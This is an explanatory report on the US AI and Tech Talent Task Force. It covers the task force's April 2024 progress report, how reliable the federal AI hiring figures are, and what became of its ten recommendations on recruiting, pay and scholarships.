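# Progress reports of the US AI and Technology Talent Task Force

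## What was the task force, and what did it publish?

The AI and Technology Talent Task Force was a White House body that coordinated and tracked the hiring of artificial intelligence (AI) staff across the US government. President Joe Biden called for it in Executive Order 14110 on AI, which he signed on October 30, 2023. The order gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, from testing AI models to writing rules for the government's use of AI, but the agencies were short of people who could do the work. Biden therefore also started a recruitment drive, called the AI talent surge, and made the task force responsible for speeding it up and tracking the hiring.

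The members used a shorter name, the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. They sent Biden one full report, in April 2024. Most other public information about their work comes from fact sheets by the White House and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency.

### What Biden asked for

Section 10.2(b) of the order sets out the task force's mandate. The full order is printed in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2023). Biden gave his deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed, 45 days to convene the group. Reed was to coordinate with the directors of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending and management. He was also to consult the National Cyber Director.

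Biden named the members by office. They were the director of OPM, the head of the Technology Transformation Services at the General Services Administration (GSA), the President's personnel chief, and people from the agencies' technology talent programs. The councils of the agencies' personnel chiefs, chief data officers and AI leads each sent a representative.

The stated purpose was "to accelerate and track the hiring of AI and AI-enabling talent", and four duties followed from it:

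- Track progress on AI capacity across the government and report on it to the President within 180 days, with recommendations for increasing that capacity further.
- Identify and circulate good practice in attracting, hiring, training and keeping AI staff, including practice on diversity and accessibility, and in budgeting for them.
- Coordinate fellowship programs, agency talent programs and personnel offices so that they could make hires and place people where there were gaps.
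- Convene a forum in which AI professionals from different agencies could compare notes, partly to improve retention.

Only the reporting duty had a deadline. Biden set no hiring target in this section, and he did not ask for a second report or require the task force to publish the first. Agencies did the hiring, OPM decided which shortcuts they could use, and the task force was given no power to appoint staff.

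The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported in *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) that Reed convened the task force on November 17, 2023, almost four weeks early. Officials told GAO that the group met weekly at first and monthly from February 2024. GAO rated the requirement to convene the task force "fully implemented", along with the 12 other requirements it examined, but that rating covers only the convening. GAO reviewed only requirements due by the end of March 2024, so it did not assess the April report. It also repeated, without testing it, the officials' view that the task force had streamlined hiring and so helped bring in many more applicants.

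The membership lists differ slightly. In its own report, the task force left out the talent programs that Biden had named. OMB gave GAO a list that included the Office of the National Cyber Director but not OPM or the council of chief AI officers. OPM did take part, since OPM (2024) described itself as one of the agency representatives.

### How federal hiring works

Most civilian federal jobs belong to the competitive service. To fill one, an agency normally posts a vacancy on USAJOBS, the government's job site. Personnel staff check each application against the minimum qualifications for the occupation and grade, then rate the candidates who pass, often using the candidates' own answers to a questionnaire. The staff then rank the candidates or sort them into quality groups, give preference to eligible military veterans, and send the hiring manager a list to choose from. Background checks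 are also required. The whole process commonly takes three months or more. Jennifer Anastasoff of the Tech to Gov coalition, which organizes job fairs for government technology posts, told Government Executive (2024) that many willing applicants cannot understand the job descriptions or give up because they expect a long wait. At the coalition's fairs, some recruiters make tentative offers on the spot.

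Under direct hire authority, an agency still has to advertise the job and check that a candidate is qualified, but it can skip the rating and ranking and appoint a suitable person straight away. OPM can grant the authority where candidates are scarce or the need is critical. Biden told OPM to consider granting it for information technology specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers and program analysts. OPM authorized it in December 2023, and according to the task force, the grant also covered data scientists and operations researchers working on AI. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reports that about 30% of the job announcements for AI and AI-enabling roles after the order used direct hire.

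An excepted service appointment is outside the competitive system, so agencies can set their own qualifications and fill the post quickly. For the talent surge, OPM let all agencies make temporary appointments of this kind, lasting up to four years, for staff carrying out Biden's order. A direct hire, by contrast, could be permanent.

Permanent recruits also start on probation. In the competitive service, probation normally lasts one year. During that time, a manager can dismiss an employee with little formal process, and the employee has few rights of appeal. Most excepted service staff wait longer for comparable protection, usually two years. So anyone who began a one-year probation after January 20, 2024 was still serving it when the presidency changed hands a year later.

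Technologists could also enter government work through three tech talent programs. Each program recruits them centrally and sends them to work with or inside agencies, so an agency doesn't have to find and vet specialists on its own.

| Program | Home | Whom it hires | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | Executive Office of the President | Senior technologists | Staff help agencies rebuild public-facing services |
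| Presidential Innovation Fellows | GSA | Senior technology leaders | One year inside an agency as an adviser |
| US Digital Corps | GSA | Early-career technologists and data scientists | Two-year fellowship leading to a permanent federal job |

The Biden administration had created the Digital Corps, the newest of them. Biden gave all three 45 days to draw up recruitment plans for the surge and begin carrying them out, with the task force's support.

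### Who counted as AI talent

The task force recruited for "AI and AI-enabling roles", a term it took from M-24-10, OMB's March 2024 memo on how agencies should use AI. The term covers people whose positions and major duties are "important for successful and responsible AI outcomes", which is a broad definition. The task force's examples include data scientists, statisticians and computer scientists, who build and test models, and software engineers, who build the systems that run them. They also include sociologists and economists who study the effects of AI on society, lawyers and civil rights specialists who guard against its misuse, product managers, program managers who direct the introduction of new tools, and the recruiters who find all these people. The government's hiring totals for the surge may include people in any of these roles.

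The task force gave three purposes for the hiring. Some recruits would help agencies use AI themselves, by assessing possible uses, running pilots and launching the ones that worked. Others would write and enforce AI policy, which requires enough technical knowledge to protect rights, safety and privacy in practice. A third group would oversee federal research and build the infrastructure for new AI systems. In its letter to Biden, the task force also said that technology companies were cutting their trust and safety staff, who deal with the misuse of online products, and that the government meant to invest in that expertise.

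### The published record

The White House gave the first public account of the task force on January 29, 2024, in a fact sheet marking 90 days since the order. It credited the task force with leading a large-scale hiring action for data scientists and announced OPM's new hiring authorities, but did not say how many people had been hired. Two months later, in the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy* (2024), the administration committed to hiring 100 AI professionals by the summer.

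The task force's own report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government: AI Talent Surge Progress and Recommendations*, followed. It is dated Friday, April 26, 2024. The 180 days ended the next day, according to the tracker of the order that Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, maintained with two partners. The report became public on Monday, April 29, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) directed readers to it the same day.

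The document runs ten pages after the cover letter. The task force counted applications and hires, described what OPM and others had done to make hiring easier, and summarized a small survey in which 161 federal employees answered questions about gaps in staff and equipment. The document ends with ten recommendations, some for Congress and others for the President or the agencies. The task force signed the cover letter collectively, with no individual names.

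After April, other offices published the updates. In June 2024 Deirdre Mulligan, the principal deputy US chief technology officer, wrote about the surge on the OSTP website, reporting that thousands of AI professionals had applied for federal work (Mulligan, 2024, *Growing the Commitment to Public Service in the Technology Ecosystem*). The White House published new hiring counts on July 26, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), and on October 30, the first anniversary of the order. OPM repeated the October figure in a news release on November 12. The total rose from over 150 hires in April to over 250 in the fall. Each later fact sheet has only a few lines on hiring, among dozens of items on other parts of the order, and none has a breakdown like the one in the April report.

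No later or closing report by the task force has surfaced, although officials called the April document the "6-month report" in the July fact sheet, which suggests the first of a series. The October fact sheet would have been the natural place to announce a one-year report, but it doesn't mention one. When OPM listed its contributions to the surge two weeks later, it named only the April document. This is consistent with the order, in which Biden asked for a single report. The task force may still have updated the President privately, which these papers would not show.

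### Revocation, and where to find the report

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, which ended the task force's mandate. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) notes that he did so through Executive Order 14148. In April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10, the memo that had defined AI-enabling roles, though agencies must still have a chief AI officer. TIME reported that most of the surge's recruits were soon out of government.

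The National Archives keeps the Biden White House fact sheets on a frozen copy of the White House website. The task force's report, the Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), was a PDF on the White House's separate AI website. A plain-text version is also available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. This unofficial copy omits the table of hires by program and runs footnote numbers into the text, so the "over 500" further hires that agencies planned, marked with footnote 7, appears as "over 5007".

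## How many people were hired, and how reliable are the figures?

The government reported hiring at least 172 people into AI and AI-enabling roles in the first five months of the talent surge, and over 250 in the first year. Agencies reported their hires to the White House, which published little more than totals, and no outside audit has surfaced. The totals are probably right about the scale, a few hundred people, but they don't show how many were AI specialists.

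### The April 2024 count

The only breakdown of the hires is a table in the April report. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force sorted the hires by the program or agency that recruited them and compared the number of AI applicants with "previous cycles or periods".

| Hiring pathway | Change in applicants | Hires, Oct. 30, 2023 to Mar. 31, 2024 | Planned hires, Apr. 1 to Aug. 31, 2024 | Planned hires, Sept. 1, 2024 to Sept. 30, 2025 |
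|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 2,325% | 1 | 7 | To be determined |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 | To be determined |
| US Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 | To be determined |
| Agency hiring | ~200% | 150+ | – | 500+ (without the Defense Department) |
| **Total** | **~288%** | **172+** | **72+** | **500+** |

The "over 150" figure that the White House publicized in April counts only the agencies' hires and leaves out the 22 people who came through the tech talent programs. More than 15 agencies had hired at least one person, so the average was about ten each. The task force didn't name the agencies.

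Agencies also told the task force that they needed over 350 more people to meet current needs, beyond the 500 they planned to hire. They were therefore short of at least 850 people and planned to recruit about three-fifths of them. An article on the trade site FedManager, *“Unprecedented” Interest in Federal AI Jobs; AI Competency Model Released*, misreported the 350 as the number still needed "to hit hiring goals".

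In a note under the table, the task force reported that the Defense Department planned to hire over 2,500 AI and AI-enabling staff "by FY24" and over 9,000 "by FY25". It is unclear from the wording whether the 9,000 includes the 2,500, though press reports treated them as separate groups of hires for two successive years. Either way, the larger figure is 18 times the number that all the other agencies together planned to hire.

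Probably no one could have checked it. Four months earlier, GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve DOD's Workforce Management* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the jobs that required AI skills. Without that baseline, the department could not reliably forecast how many more people it needed. It later told GAO that it would label the relevant jobs in its personnel data by September 2026, but as of September 2025 GAO had received no further update and still listed the recommendation as open.

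### What the plan added up to

The task force wrote in its April report that the tech talent programs were on track to bring in "94 by the summer", counting the 22 people they had already hired and the 72 they expected to hire by the end of August. Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* correctly gave 94 as the total since the fall. FedManager, however, reported that "another 94" were on the way, and GAO, relaying information from OMB, also described the 94 as additional. This mistake overstates by 22 how many people the programs still had to hire. It doesn't affect the grand total, because the agencies' 150 hires exclude the programs' 22, so 150 plus 94 comes to the same 244 as 172 plus 72.

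The confusion over the 500 was more serious. The plan was to hire these people in addition to everyone recruited by the end of August 2024. In July, after the White House announced that the surge had passed 200 hires, Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* described the administration as "nearly halfway to its goal" of 500. CDO Magazine (2024) repeated this on August 1. But the government had made at least 172 of those 200 hires before April, when all 500 were still to come, so they did not count toward the goal. In early 2025, Lawfare, a site on law and national security, correctly gave the plan as more than 500 hires between September 2024 and September 2025.

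Read correctly, the plan implied about 244 hires by the end of August 2024 and about 744 by the end of September 2025. The 200 hires as of July were 27% of the later total. Both totals are minimums. The task force entered a dash for agency hiring between April and August, so 244 is correct only if agencies planned to hire nobody outside the tech talent programs in those five months. In the body of the report, the task force wrote only that agencies would make the 500 hires "through FY25", with no starting date, so some of them may have been planned for those months.

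The official totals came close to the August figure of 244, though hiring may have reached it a little late. The White House reported over 200 hires on July 26, 2024, and over 250 on October 30. The count must have passed 244 between those dates, but nobody published a figure for the end of August.

If all the totals cover the same kinds of jobs, hiring slowed from about 34 people a month up to the end of March 2024 to about 11 a month from then until the end of October. To reach 744 by September 2025, the government would then have needed to hire about 45 a month. Trump revoked the order less than five months into the period set for hiring the 500, and no later total has surfaced. In spring 2025, former officials gave TIME a count of "more than 200", according to *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025).

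Most of the tech talent programs' own plans fell somewhat short too:

- The Presidential Innovation Fellows planned an AI cohort of 13. They took on 11, according to Government Executive's *GSA announces 11 new Presidential Innovation Fellows to focus on AI* (2024).
- The US Digital Corps planned to hire 80 fellows in 2024, 52 of them in AI and AI-enabling roles, and GSA was still expecting more than 50 such fellows that August. In the event, GSA (2024) welcomed 70 fellows, with more than 40 assigned to AI-related projects. That may be a slightly narrower category.
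- The Department of Homeland Security, which was recruiting 50 people for an AI Corps of its own, had 15 in place by late July, as Federal News Network reported, and over 30 by the end of October.

These three groups total at least 81 people, which, added to the 172 hired by March, makes at least 253, almost exactly the October total. The other agencies, which had supplied most of the early recruits, would then account for almost none of the later ones. They may have hired very few AI staff after March, or the White House may never have gathered their later numbers. "Over 250" could also mean a much higher figure, though officials had little reason to understate their success.

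On March 28, 2024, the White House announced the smaller of the administration's public targets, to hire 100 AI professionals by the summer. The administration had probably already met it, since the task force's count was more than 172 when it closed three days later. The pledge referred to people who would promote the "trustworthy and safe use of AI", so officials may have meant a narrower group, but they never reported on that group separately.

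### Who was in the count

The task force noted under its table that agencies reported their own numbers. It did not explain what agencies had to count, so a hire could mean someone who had accepted an offer or someone who had started work. It also isn't clear whether agencies included data scientists who moved from another agency. The totals are cumulative, so they don't subtract people who left.

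The broad definition of AI and AI-enabling roles matters more, because a reader who takes "AI hires" to mean AI specialists would be misled. The table counts 21 Presidential Innovation Fellows as AI hires by March. They were the whole class that GSA announced that month in *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI*. It was a general class, assigned to modernize technology at 14 agencies, and GSA described the AI cohort as still to come. Some of the 21 surely worked on AI, and product managers and engineers qualify under the definition whether or not they build models.

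The US Digital Service seems to have been much stricter about which hires it counted. The task force credited it with 23 new technologists during the surge but counted only one of them as an AI or AI-enabling hire by the end of March. If another program counted everyone it hired, the combined figure depends partly on how each program counted. In the text, the Digital Service was also about to hire eight more AI and AI-enabling experts by May 1, while the table lists seven by the end of August.

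The task force separated AI specialists from other hires only once. It expected the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps to hire 114 technologists in 2024, of whom 35 would be "AI-specific" and 51 "AI-enabling". Specialists would therefore make up about 40% of the 86 people in the AI count. There is no similar split for the 150 agency hires, who could have been more or less technical than this group.

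The later totals may not measure the same thing as the earlier count. In July, the White House described its 200 hires as serving "both national security and non-national security missions", a phrase missing from the April report. The total can't have included Defense Department hiring on anything like the planned scale, which was 2,500 recruits. It may have included some defense or intelligence staff whom the earlier count left out, in which case the real growth since March was even smaller. By October, the White House was counting "AI practitioners", which sounds narrower than April's term, "AI and AI-enabling professionals". Officials didn't explain the change, which may just be loose drafting.

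### Applications and job fairs

Interest in the jobs rose. In the two weeks after Biden signed the order, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps received over 2,500 applications for AI and AI-enabling roles. OMB officials told GAO that, by February 2024, the ai.gov/apply website had directed about 2,300 applications to those two programs, as well as to the Digital Service and a technology team at the Census Bureau. The Digital Corps received more than 2,000 applications for its 2024 class, its most ever, and accepted about one applicant in 30. These figures overlap, so they can't be added.

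The percentages are harder to trust. The task force wrote that applications for AI and AI-enabling roles had "doubled" between January and March 2024, compared with similar periods in 2022 and 2023. But in the table, it put the change in applicants for agency jobs at about 200%, which would be a tripling. Most likely, the table gives the new number of applicants as a percentage of the old number instead of the increase, but the two statements may also cover different periods or different jobs.

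The 288% average has a similar problem. In the text, it is the average increase for the tech talent programs in the month after the order, but in the table it appears in the bottom row, as though it also covered agency hiring. The simple average of the percentages is 1,035% for the three programs and 826% with the agencies included, both far above 288%. A weighted average could be as low as 288% if the programs with smaller increases had far more applicants, but the task force didn't publish the numbers needed to check.

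The largest increase, 2,325% at the Digital Service, started from a small base. The service attracted 3,109 new applicants during the surge, 507 of whom had AI or AI-enabling expertise. If the percentage refers to those 507, the comparison group was only about 21 people. By the end of March, the service had made one AI hire, assumed here to be one of the 507. Federal hiring is slow, and some of the others were still being considered, but even a surge of applicants this large is a poor indicator of how many people will join the government.

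The task force reported that 32 federal agencies promoted about 100 jobs to 4,500 prospective applicants at the fall 2023 Tech to Gov job fair and made over a hundred hires as a result. It didn't say how many of those hires were for AI jobs, or whether they were part of the 150. For the AI-focused Tech to Gov fair on April 18, 2024, the task force counted over 800 technologists, whereas OPM later counted more than 1,700 registered attendees. OPM's figure may include people who registered but didn't attend. Both put the number of one-on-one conversations at 1,700 or a little more.

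Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* (2024) reported that nearly 4,700 people had attended at least one of four fairs by July. That is hard to reconcile with 4,500 at a single fair, unless most visitors attended more than one fair or the 4,500 included people who never attended. In October the White House gave another figure, over 3,000 job seekers at three fairs. OPM reported that the fair held that month had over 2,000 registered attendees and about 3,400 people on a waiting list, the most interest in any of the events so far.

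### Job listings as an outside check

The best independent evidence comes from *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. A researcher downloaded more than 165,000 federal job listings posted on USAJOBS between January 2016 and March 2026 in the seven occupational groups where AI staff were most likely to work, including data science, computer science and information technology. The researcher identified the technical jobs and those that mentioned AI using keywords drafted by a language model and revised by hand.

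In 2024, agencies sought AI skills in 318 listings, up from 184 in 2021. The 2024 listings made up about 8% of that year's technical listings, which implies a total of roughly 4,000. Brookings attributed the increase to the talent surge. Some of it might have happened anyway, since AI listings had been rising from zero in 2016, but the 73% rise over three years supports the task force's basic claim that agencies were looking for more AI staff.

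Job listings can't confirm that agencies hired 250 people, because one listing can lead to many appointments or to none. In January 2024, for example, OPM posted a single data scientist announcement on behalf of several agencies, each of which could hire from the same pool of candidates. Other agencies may have cancelled a search or failed to find anybody suitable. Someone who answered a listing in November may also not have started work until the following year.

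The two measures also cover different jobs. The lawyers, sociologists and recruiters in the task force's count fall outside the seven occupational groups, and fellows who applied directly to a tech talent program may not appear in the listings. Conversely, a listing can mention AI as one desirable skill among many for a job that no agency would have reported as an AI hire. The closeness of the two figures, 318 listings and 250 hires, is therefore partly coincidence. Still, the listings rule out a civilian hiring drive many times larger or smaller than the White House described.

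Job listings are more useful for checking the claim about faster hiring. Brookings found that nearly 33% of AI listings referred to some form of expedited hiring, compared with 17% of other technical listings. The difference suggests that agencies did use expedited hiring more often for AI staff. The 33% is close to the task force's 30% for direct hire, although "expedited hiring" may include other authorities, and Brookings did not limit its percentage to the period after October 2023. These percentages are shares of listings, not of people hired. The Department of Homeland Security used direct hire authority to recruit its whole AI Corps, so the share of people hired this way could be well above 30%.

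The listings also give some idea of what happened to the 500. Brookings found 160 listings posted between the start of 2025 and March 2026 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, about half the number posted in 2024 alone.

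## Which barriers did the report find, and what happened to its recommendations?

The barriers in the task force's April report fall into five groups: too little money, pay below private-sector levels, too few recruiters who understood technical jobs, a confusing application process, and too few technologists choosing government careers. The task force made ten recommendations for removing them. The clearest result was new guidance on hiring, which OMB and OPM issued within four months. A scholarship program began in 2026 in a narrower form, and outside organizations pledged money for public service careers. Most of the other ideas either predate the report or have no known outcome.

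| Recommendation | Addressed to | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fund AI and tech talent | Congress | Apparently no increase for the GSA fund; other sums unlikely |
| 2. Expand recruiting capacity | Congress and agency managers | Training pilot and shared hiring; bill for AI talent teams last seen in committee |
| 3. Put the US Digital Corps and similar programs on a lasting footing | Nobody named | No new Digital Corps class found since 2024 |
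| 4. Improve USAJOBS for candidates | OPM | Unknown |
| 5. Give agency heads more authority over AI hiring and pay | Congress | Unknown |
| 6. Pilot skills-based hiring | The President | OPM guidance issued; fate of the pilot unknown |
| 7. Create an AI scholarship-for-service program | National Science Foundation | Started in 2026, combined with cybersecurity |
| 8. Support public service careers in technology | Universities, companies, funders and others | Nearly $100 million in commitments |
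| 9. Issue guidance on the hiring experience | OMB and OPM | Issued in August 2024 |
| 10. Explore talent exchanges with other countries | The task force itself | Unknown |

### Money

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force urged Congress to provide sustained funding for AI staff. It supported these requests from Biden's budget for fiscal year 2025:

- $70 million for agencies to promote responsible AI innovation and establish chief AI officers
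- $20 million for AI and tech talent at the US Digital Service
- $8 million to hire AI and AI-enabling staff for digital service teams at eleven agencies
- $5 million for GSA to train federal employees in AI
- $5 million for OPM to run a recruiting team serving all agencies
- $2 million for the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Digital Corps to hire and support more people

The requests total $110 million if none overlap. Biden had already sent them to Congress, so the task force was backing existing plans.

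The report also recommended that Congress lift a cap on the Federal Citizen Services Fund, the GSA account behind the two fellowship programs. The cap limits what the fund can receive and spend in a year, including payments from other agencies. Agencies reimburse GSA for their fellows, so GSA could be unable to accept an agency's payment for a fellow if the fund had reached the cap. In its budget request for fiscal year 2025, *Federal Citizen Services Fund*, GSA expected other agencies' payments for all the fund's services to grow from $36.5 million in 2023 to $106 million in 2025. This recommendation wasn't new either, since GSA was repeating an earlier request to remove the cap.

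Congress never passed a regular budget for fiscal year 2025. Budget documents on govinfo show that GSA operated under a full-year continuing resolution, which mostly holds spending at the previous year's level. GSA had asked for $97 million for the fund, but the spending approvals in OpenOMB's *Federal Citizen Services Fund* suggest it received $75 million. Another approval published by OpenOMB, apparently from the previous year, shows the same appropriation. The cap probably stayed in place, since continuing resolutions normally carry over existing conditions.

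The other sums are harder to trace because Congress would have spread them across many agencies' budgets. The continuing resolution makes new money for them unlikely. In any case, FedScoop reported that the Trump administration turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, part of its cost-cutting drive.

### Pay

The task force acknowledged that the government cannot match private-sector pay for technical jobs. OPM's first response was a memo on the incentives, leave and flexible working arrangements that agencies could offer AI and other key technical employees. GAO (2024) listed the memo among the steps OPM had taken for the talent surge. But OPM described the contents as "existing benefits, flexibilities, and incentives", so agencies already had the powers it covered. OPM says it also shared the memo at its review meetings with individual agencies. It is unknown how many AI staff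 received extra pay as a result.

Larger changes needed a law. The task force suggested that Congress give agency heads powers over AI staff like those available for cybersecurity staff, including excepted service hiring, pay incentives and support for job rotations. It also backed a legislative proposal by OPM, which would:

- raise the limits on special salary rates, which are higher pay scales for jobs that are hard to fill, in cybersecurity, information technology, science and engineering
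- raise the limits on student loan repayments and on pay for individual posts that require extremely high expertise
- allow OPM to let agencies exceed the normal limits on retention bonuses without asking it each time
- create new payments for critical skills and for being on call

OPM had sent this proposal to Congress before the task force published its report. It is unclear whether Congress acted on any part of it.

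The Trump administration later used the standard federal pay scale to offer fairly high salaries to early-career technologists. Its US Tech Force program planned to place most recruits in the second- and third-highest grades, at about $130,000 to $195,000 a year, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). These salaries do much less to attract senior AI researchers, whom the largest technology companies pay far more.

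### Recruiters and fellowship programs

Personnel staff who fill all kinds of federal jobs may struggle to explain a machine learning job or find suitable candidates. Before April 2024, OMB had asked agencies to name an official to coordinate AI hiring, and OPM had set up a working group where these officials could meet recruiters and personnel staff. The council of chief data officers had built a library of job descriptions for agencies to reuse. A four-month training course for hiring staff was due to start that summer. In November, OPM still called the course a pilot and did not say how many people had taken it.

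In its second recommendation, the task force asked Congress to support a dedicated technical recruiting team that would work across agencies. It also wanted managers to treat hiring as a core duty and give their staff time for it. It modeled the team on a section of the Chance to Compete Act of 2022, a bill that had not become law. Congress passed a later version in December 2024. The new law allows agencies and OPM to set up talent teams, and it pushes agencies to test applicants' skills instead of relying on self-assessments. Because the 2022 bill predates the task force, little credit for the law belongs to the report.

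A year later, in December 2025, members of both parties introduced a closer match, Congress' *AI Talent Act* (2025), which would create technology and AI talent teams in federal agencies. The teams would help write job announcements, find candidates and assess them, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025), the bill's lead sponsor in the House. Government Executive's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent* (2025) pointed out that the government had lost hundreds of thousands of employees that year, including AI staff. The teams would therefore now partly be replacing people who had left. In June 2026 the House bill was still in committee, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI Talent Act*.

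The Trump administration also began pressing agencies to prioritize technical hiring. In 2026 guidance on staffing plans, OPM told them to reserve posts and money for technology and early-career hires. It set a government-wide goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers, according to Nextgov's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026). The guidance resembles what the task force wanted from managers, but OPM based it on a Trump executive order.

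The third recommendation was to "institutionalize" the US Digital Corps and other tech talent programs so that they could keep hiring. The task force didn't say whether this required a law, a permanent budget or both. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program already had permanent status. The Digital Corps was at greater risk because GSA had developed it with pandemic relief money that was about to expire. Yet it was one of the few technology fellowships that offered a direct route to a permanent job.

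The U.S. Digital Corps has continued to produce federal employees, but it seems to have stopped recruiting. It announced in a newsletter that applications for a 2025 class would open on January 7, 2025, with a limit of 400 in each of five fields. Trump froze federal hiring less than two weeks later. The Wikipedia article *United States Digital Corps* attributes the lack of a 2025 class to the freeze. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, also treats the 70 fellows of 2024 as the most recent group. In July 2026, the Digital Corps website still listed the 2025 round as closed and gave no date for another.

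That same month 71 fellows graduated, the largest class so far. Kuang (2026), the program's director, reported in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87% of them, about 62 people, were staying in full-time government roles. Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026) confirmed the class size and reported that some graduates were leaving for the private sector. The retention rate supports the task force's case for keeping the program. But since the fellowship lasts two years, these graduates may have been the last fellows still serving.

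In November 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reported on a House bill that would help fellows stay in government. The bill would matter most to people in programs such as the Tech Force, which assigns them to agencies for two years. The Digital Corps already led to permanent jobs, so it needs new fellows more than it needs the bill.

### The application process

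Three recommendations dealt with applying for a federal job. In one, the task force asked OPM to improve USAJOBS by writing job descriptions in plain language, staying in touch with applicants and running targeted recruiting campaigns. It also wanted OPM to look into tagging jobs automatically, so that AI posts would appear on a dedicated search page, and to find out whether such pages were worth their cost. It is unclear whether OPM completed these projects.

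The task force also suggested that Biden direct OPM to pilot skills-based hiring for AI, data, technology and cybersecurity jobs. When an agency fills a job, it decides how to classify it, which minimum qualifications to require and how to assess applicants. If it makes these decisions separately, it can advertise for one set of skills and test for another. In the pilot, OPM would have based all three decisions on a single description of the skills needed.

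OPM published guidance on skills-based hiring for AI jobs in April 2024, the same month as the report, so the recommendation can't have prompted it. A 2020 law, the AI in Government Act, had already required OPM to identify AI skills. OPM consulted specialists, held focus groups and surveyed staff across the government, then produced a competency model, which lists the abilities that AI work requires. Agencies can use it to hire people without conventional degrees. OPM issued separate guidance on classifying AI jobs and on qualifications and assessments. Together these documents cover all three parts of the proposed pilot, but they leave each agency to change its own practice. There is no sign so far that the pilot itself took place.

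The ninth recommendation had the most direct result. The task force wrote that OMB and OPM "will explore issuing guidance" to improve hiring for applicants, managers and personnel staff, and the two offices issued a joint memo in August 2024. They had probably started planning the memo before the report came out, given the recommendation's wording and how quickly the memo followed.

Part of that memo dealt with pooled hiring, in which several agencies recruit from one list of candidates. *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains why this has often disappointed. Agencies don't trust screening they didn't run themselves. OPM's rules also require an agency that uses another's list to check that the original criteria suit its job, which amounts to a second screening. Some agencies screened people two or three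 times and created more work than if each had recruited separately. Others asked for candidates but then hired slowly or no longer needed them. FAS recommends letting experts whom agencies trust help design the assessment from the start.

OPM has nevertheless expanded pooled hiring under Trump. In one memo, it offered agencies 3,529 candidates it had already assessed, 1,829 of them for technology jobs. An agency still had to select each candidate, so these are numbers of available candidates, not hires.

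### The supply of technologists

Faster hiring doesn't help if too few qualified people want the jobs. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) were already running a pilot to train 500 new AI researchers by 2025, though not all of them for government work. The task force wanted a firmer commitment, so it asked NSF to set up an AI scholarship-for-service program if money was available. In such a program, the government pays for a student's education and the student then works for the government.

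Congress had authorized such a program in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and told NSF to study whether it was needed. In the resulting report, NSF (2024) estimated that at least 10,000 federal employees worked with AI or had AI skills before the talent surge began. On that estimate, the surge's first 250 hires increased the AI workforce by at most 2.5%. NSF then projected how many AI workers the government would have to hire in 2028:

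| Growth of the federal AI workforce over five years | New AI workers needed in 2028 | Recent graduates among them (civilian jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | 730 to 1,100 | 400 to 600 |
| 100% | 2,300 to 3,400 | 1,200 to 1,900 |

These ranges depend on assumed growth rates and on a rough count of the existing workforce, since the government had no reliable way to identify its AI staff. The shortage was clearest among people with master's degrees and doctorates. NSF concluded that a scholarship was needed and feasible. It recommended starting with AI and cybersecurity and expanding to other uses of AI later, because it could first build on CyberCorps, its existing scholarship for cybersecurity students.

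NSF has so far taken only the first step. In February 2026 it invited universities to apply to a renamed program, CyberAICorps. Under NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, students must work in the AI or cybersecurity mission of a government organization for at least as long as they held the scholarship, or repay the money. Those who focus on AI take at least four AI courses and two in cybersecurity, and train to protect AI systems. A student who wants to use AI in public health or write AI policy would not fit easily into this program.

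NSF announced the first awards, to 14 universities, in July 2026. A student who starts a two-year award this fall will graduate in 2028, the year of NSF's projections. Graduates are not guaranteed a job, and OPM's pool of candidates waiting for agencies to hire them included CyberCorps scholars. The program matches the task force's recommendation fairly well, but its legal basis is the 2022 act, and NSF links it to a Trump executive order on AI education.

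The eighth recommendation was mainly for institutions outside the federal government. The task force argued that lawyers who enter public service get support from their profession that technologists lack. It suggested that universities forgive the loans of graduates who work in government and encourage professors to spend sabbaticals there, and that companies and foundations fund fellowships. It also wanted more use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow experts from universities, nonprofits and state or local governments.

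In mid-2024 the White House announced nearly $100 million in commitments from outside organizations. The link to the report is fairly strong, since Deirdre Mulligan's June 2024 post on the OSTP website had almost the same title as the recommendation. Because the commitments were made within a few months, they may include money the organizations already planned to spend, and no public account of what they paid out has surfaced. Some agencies told OPM that they were borrowing AI experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but did not say whether they were doing so more often than before.

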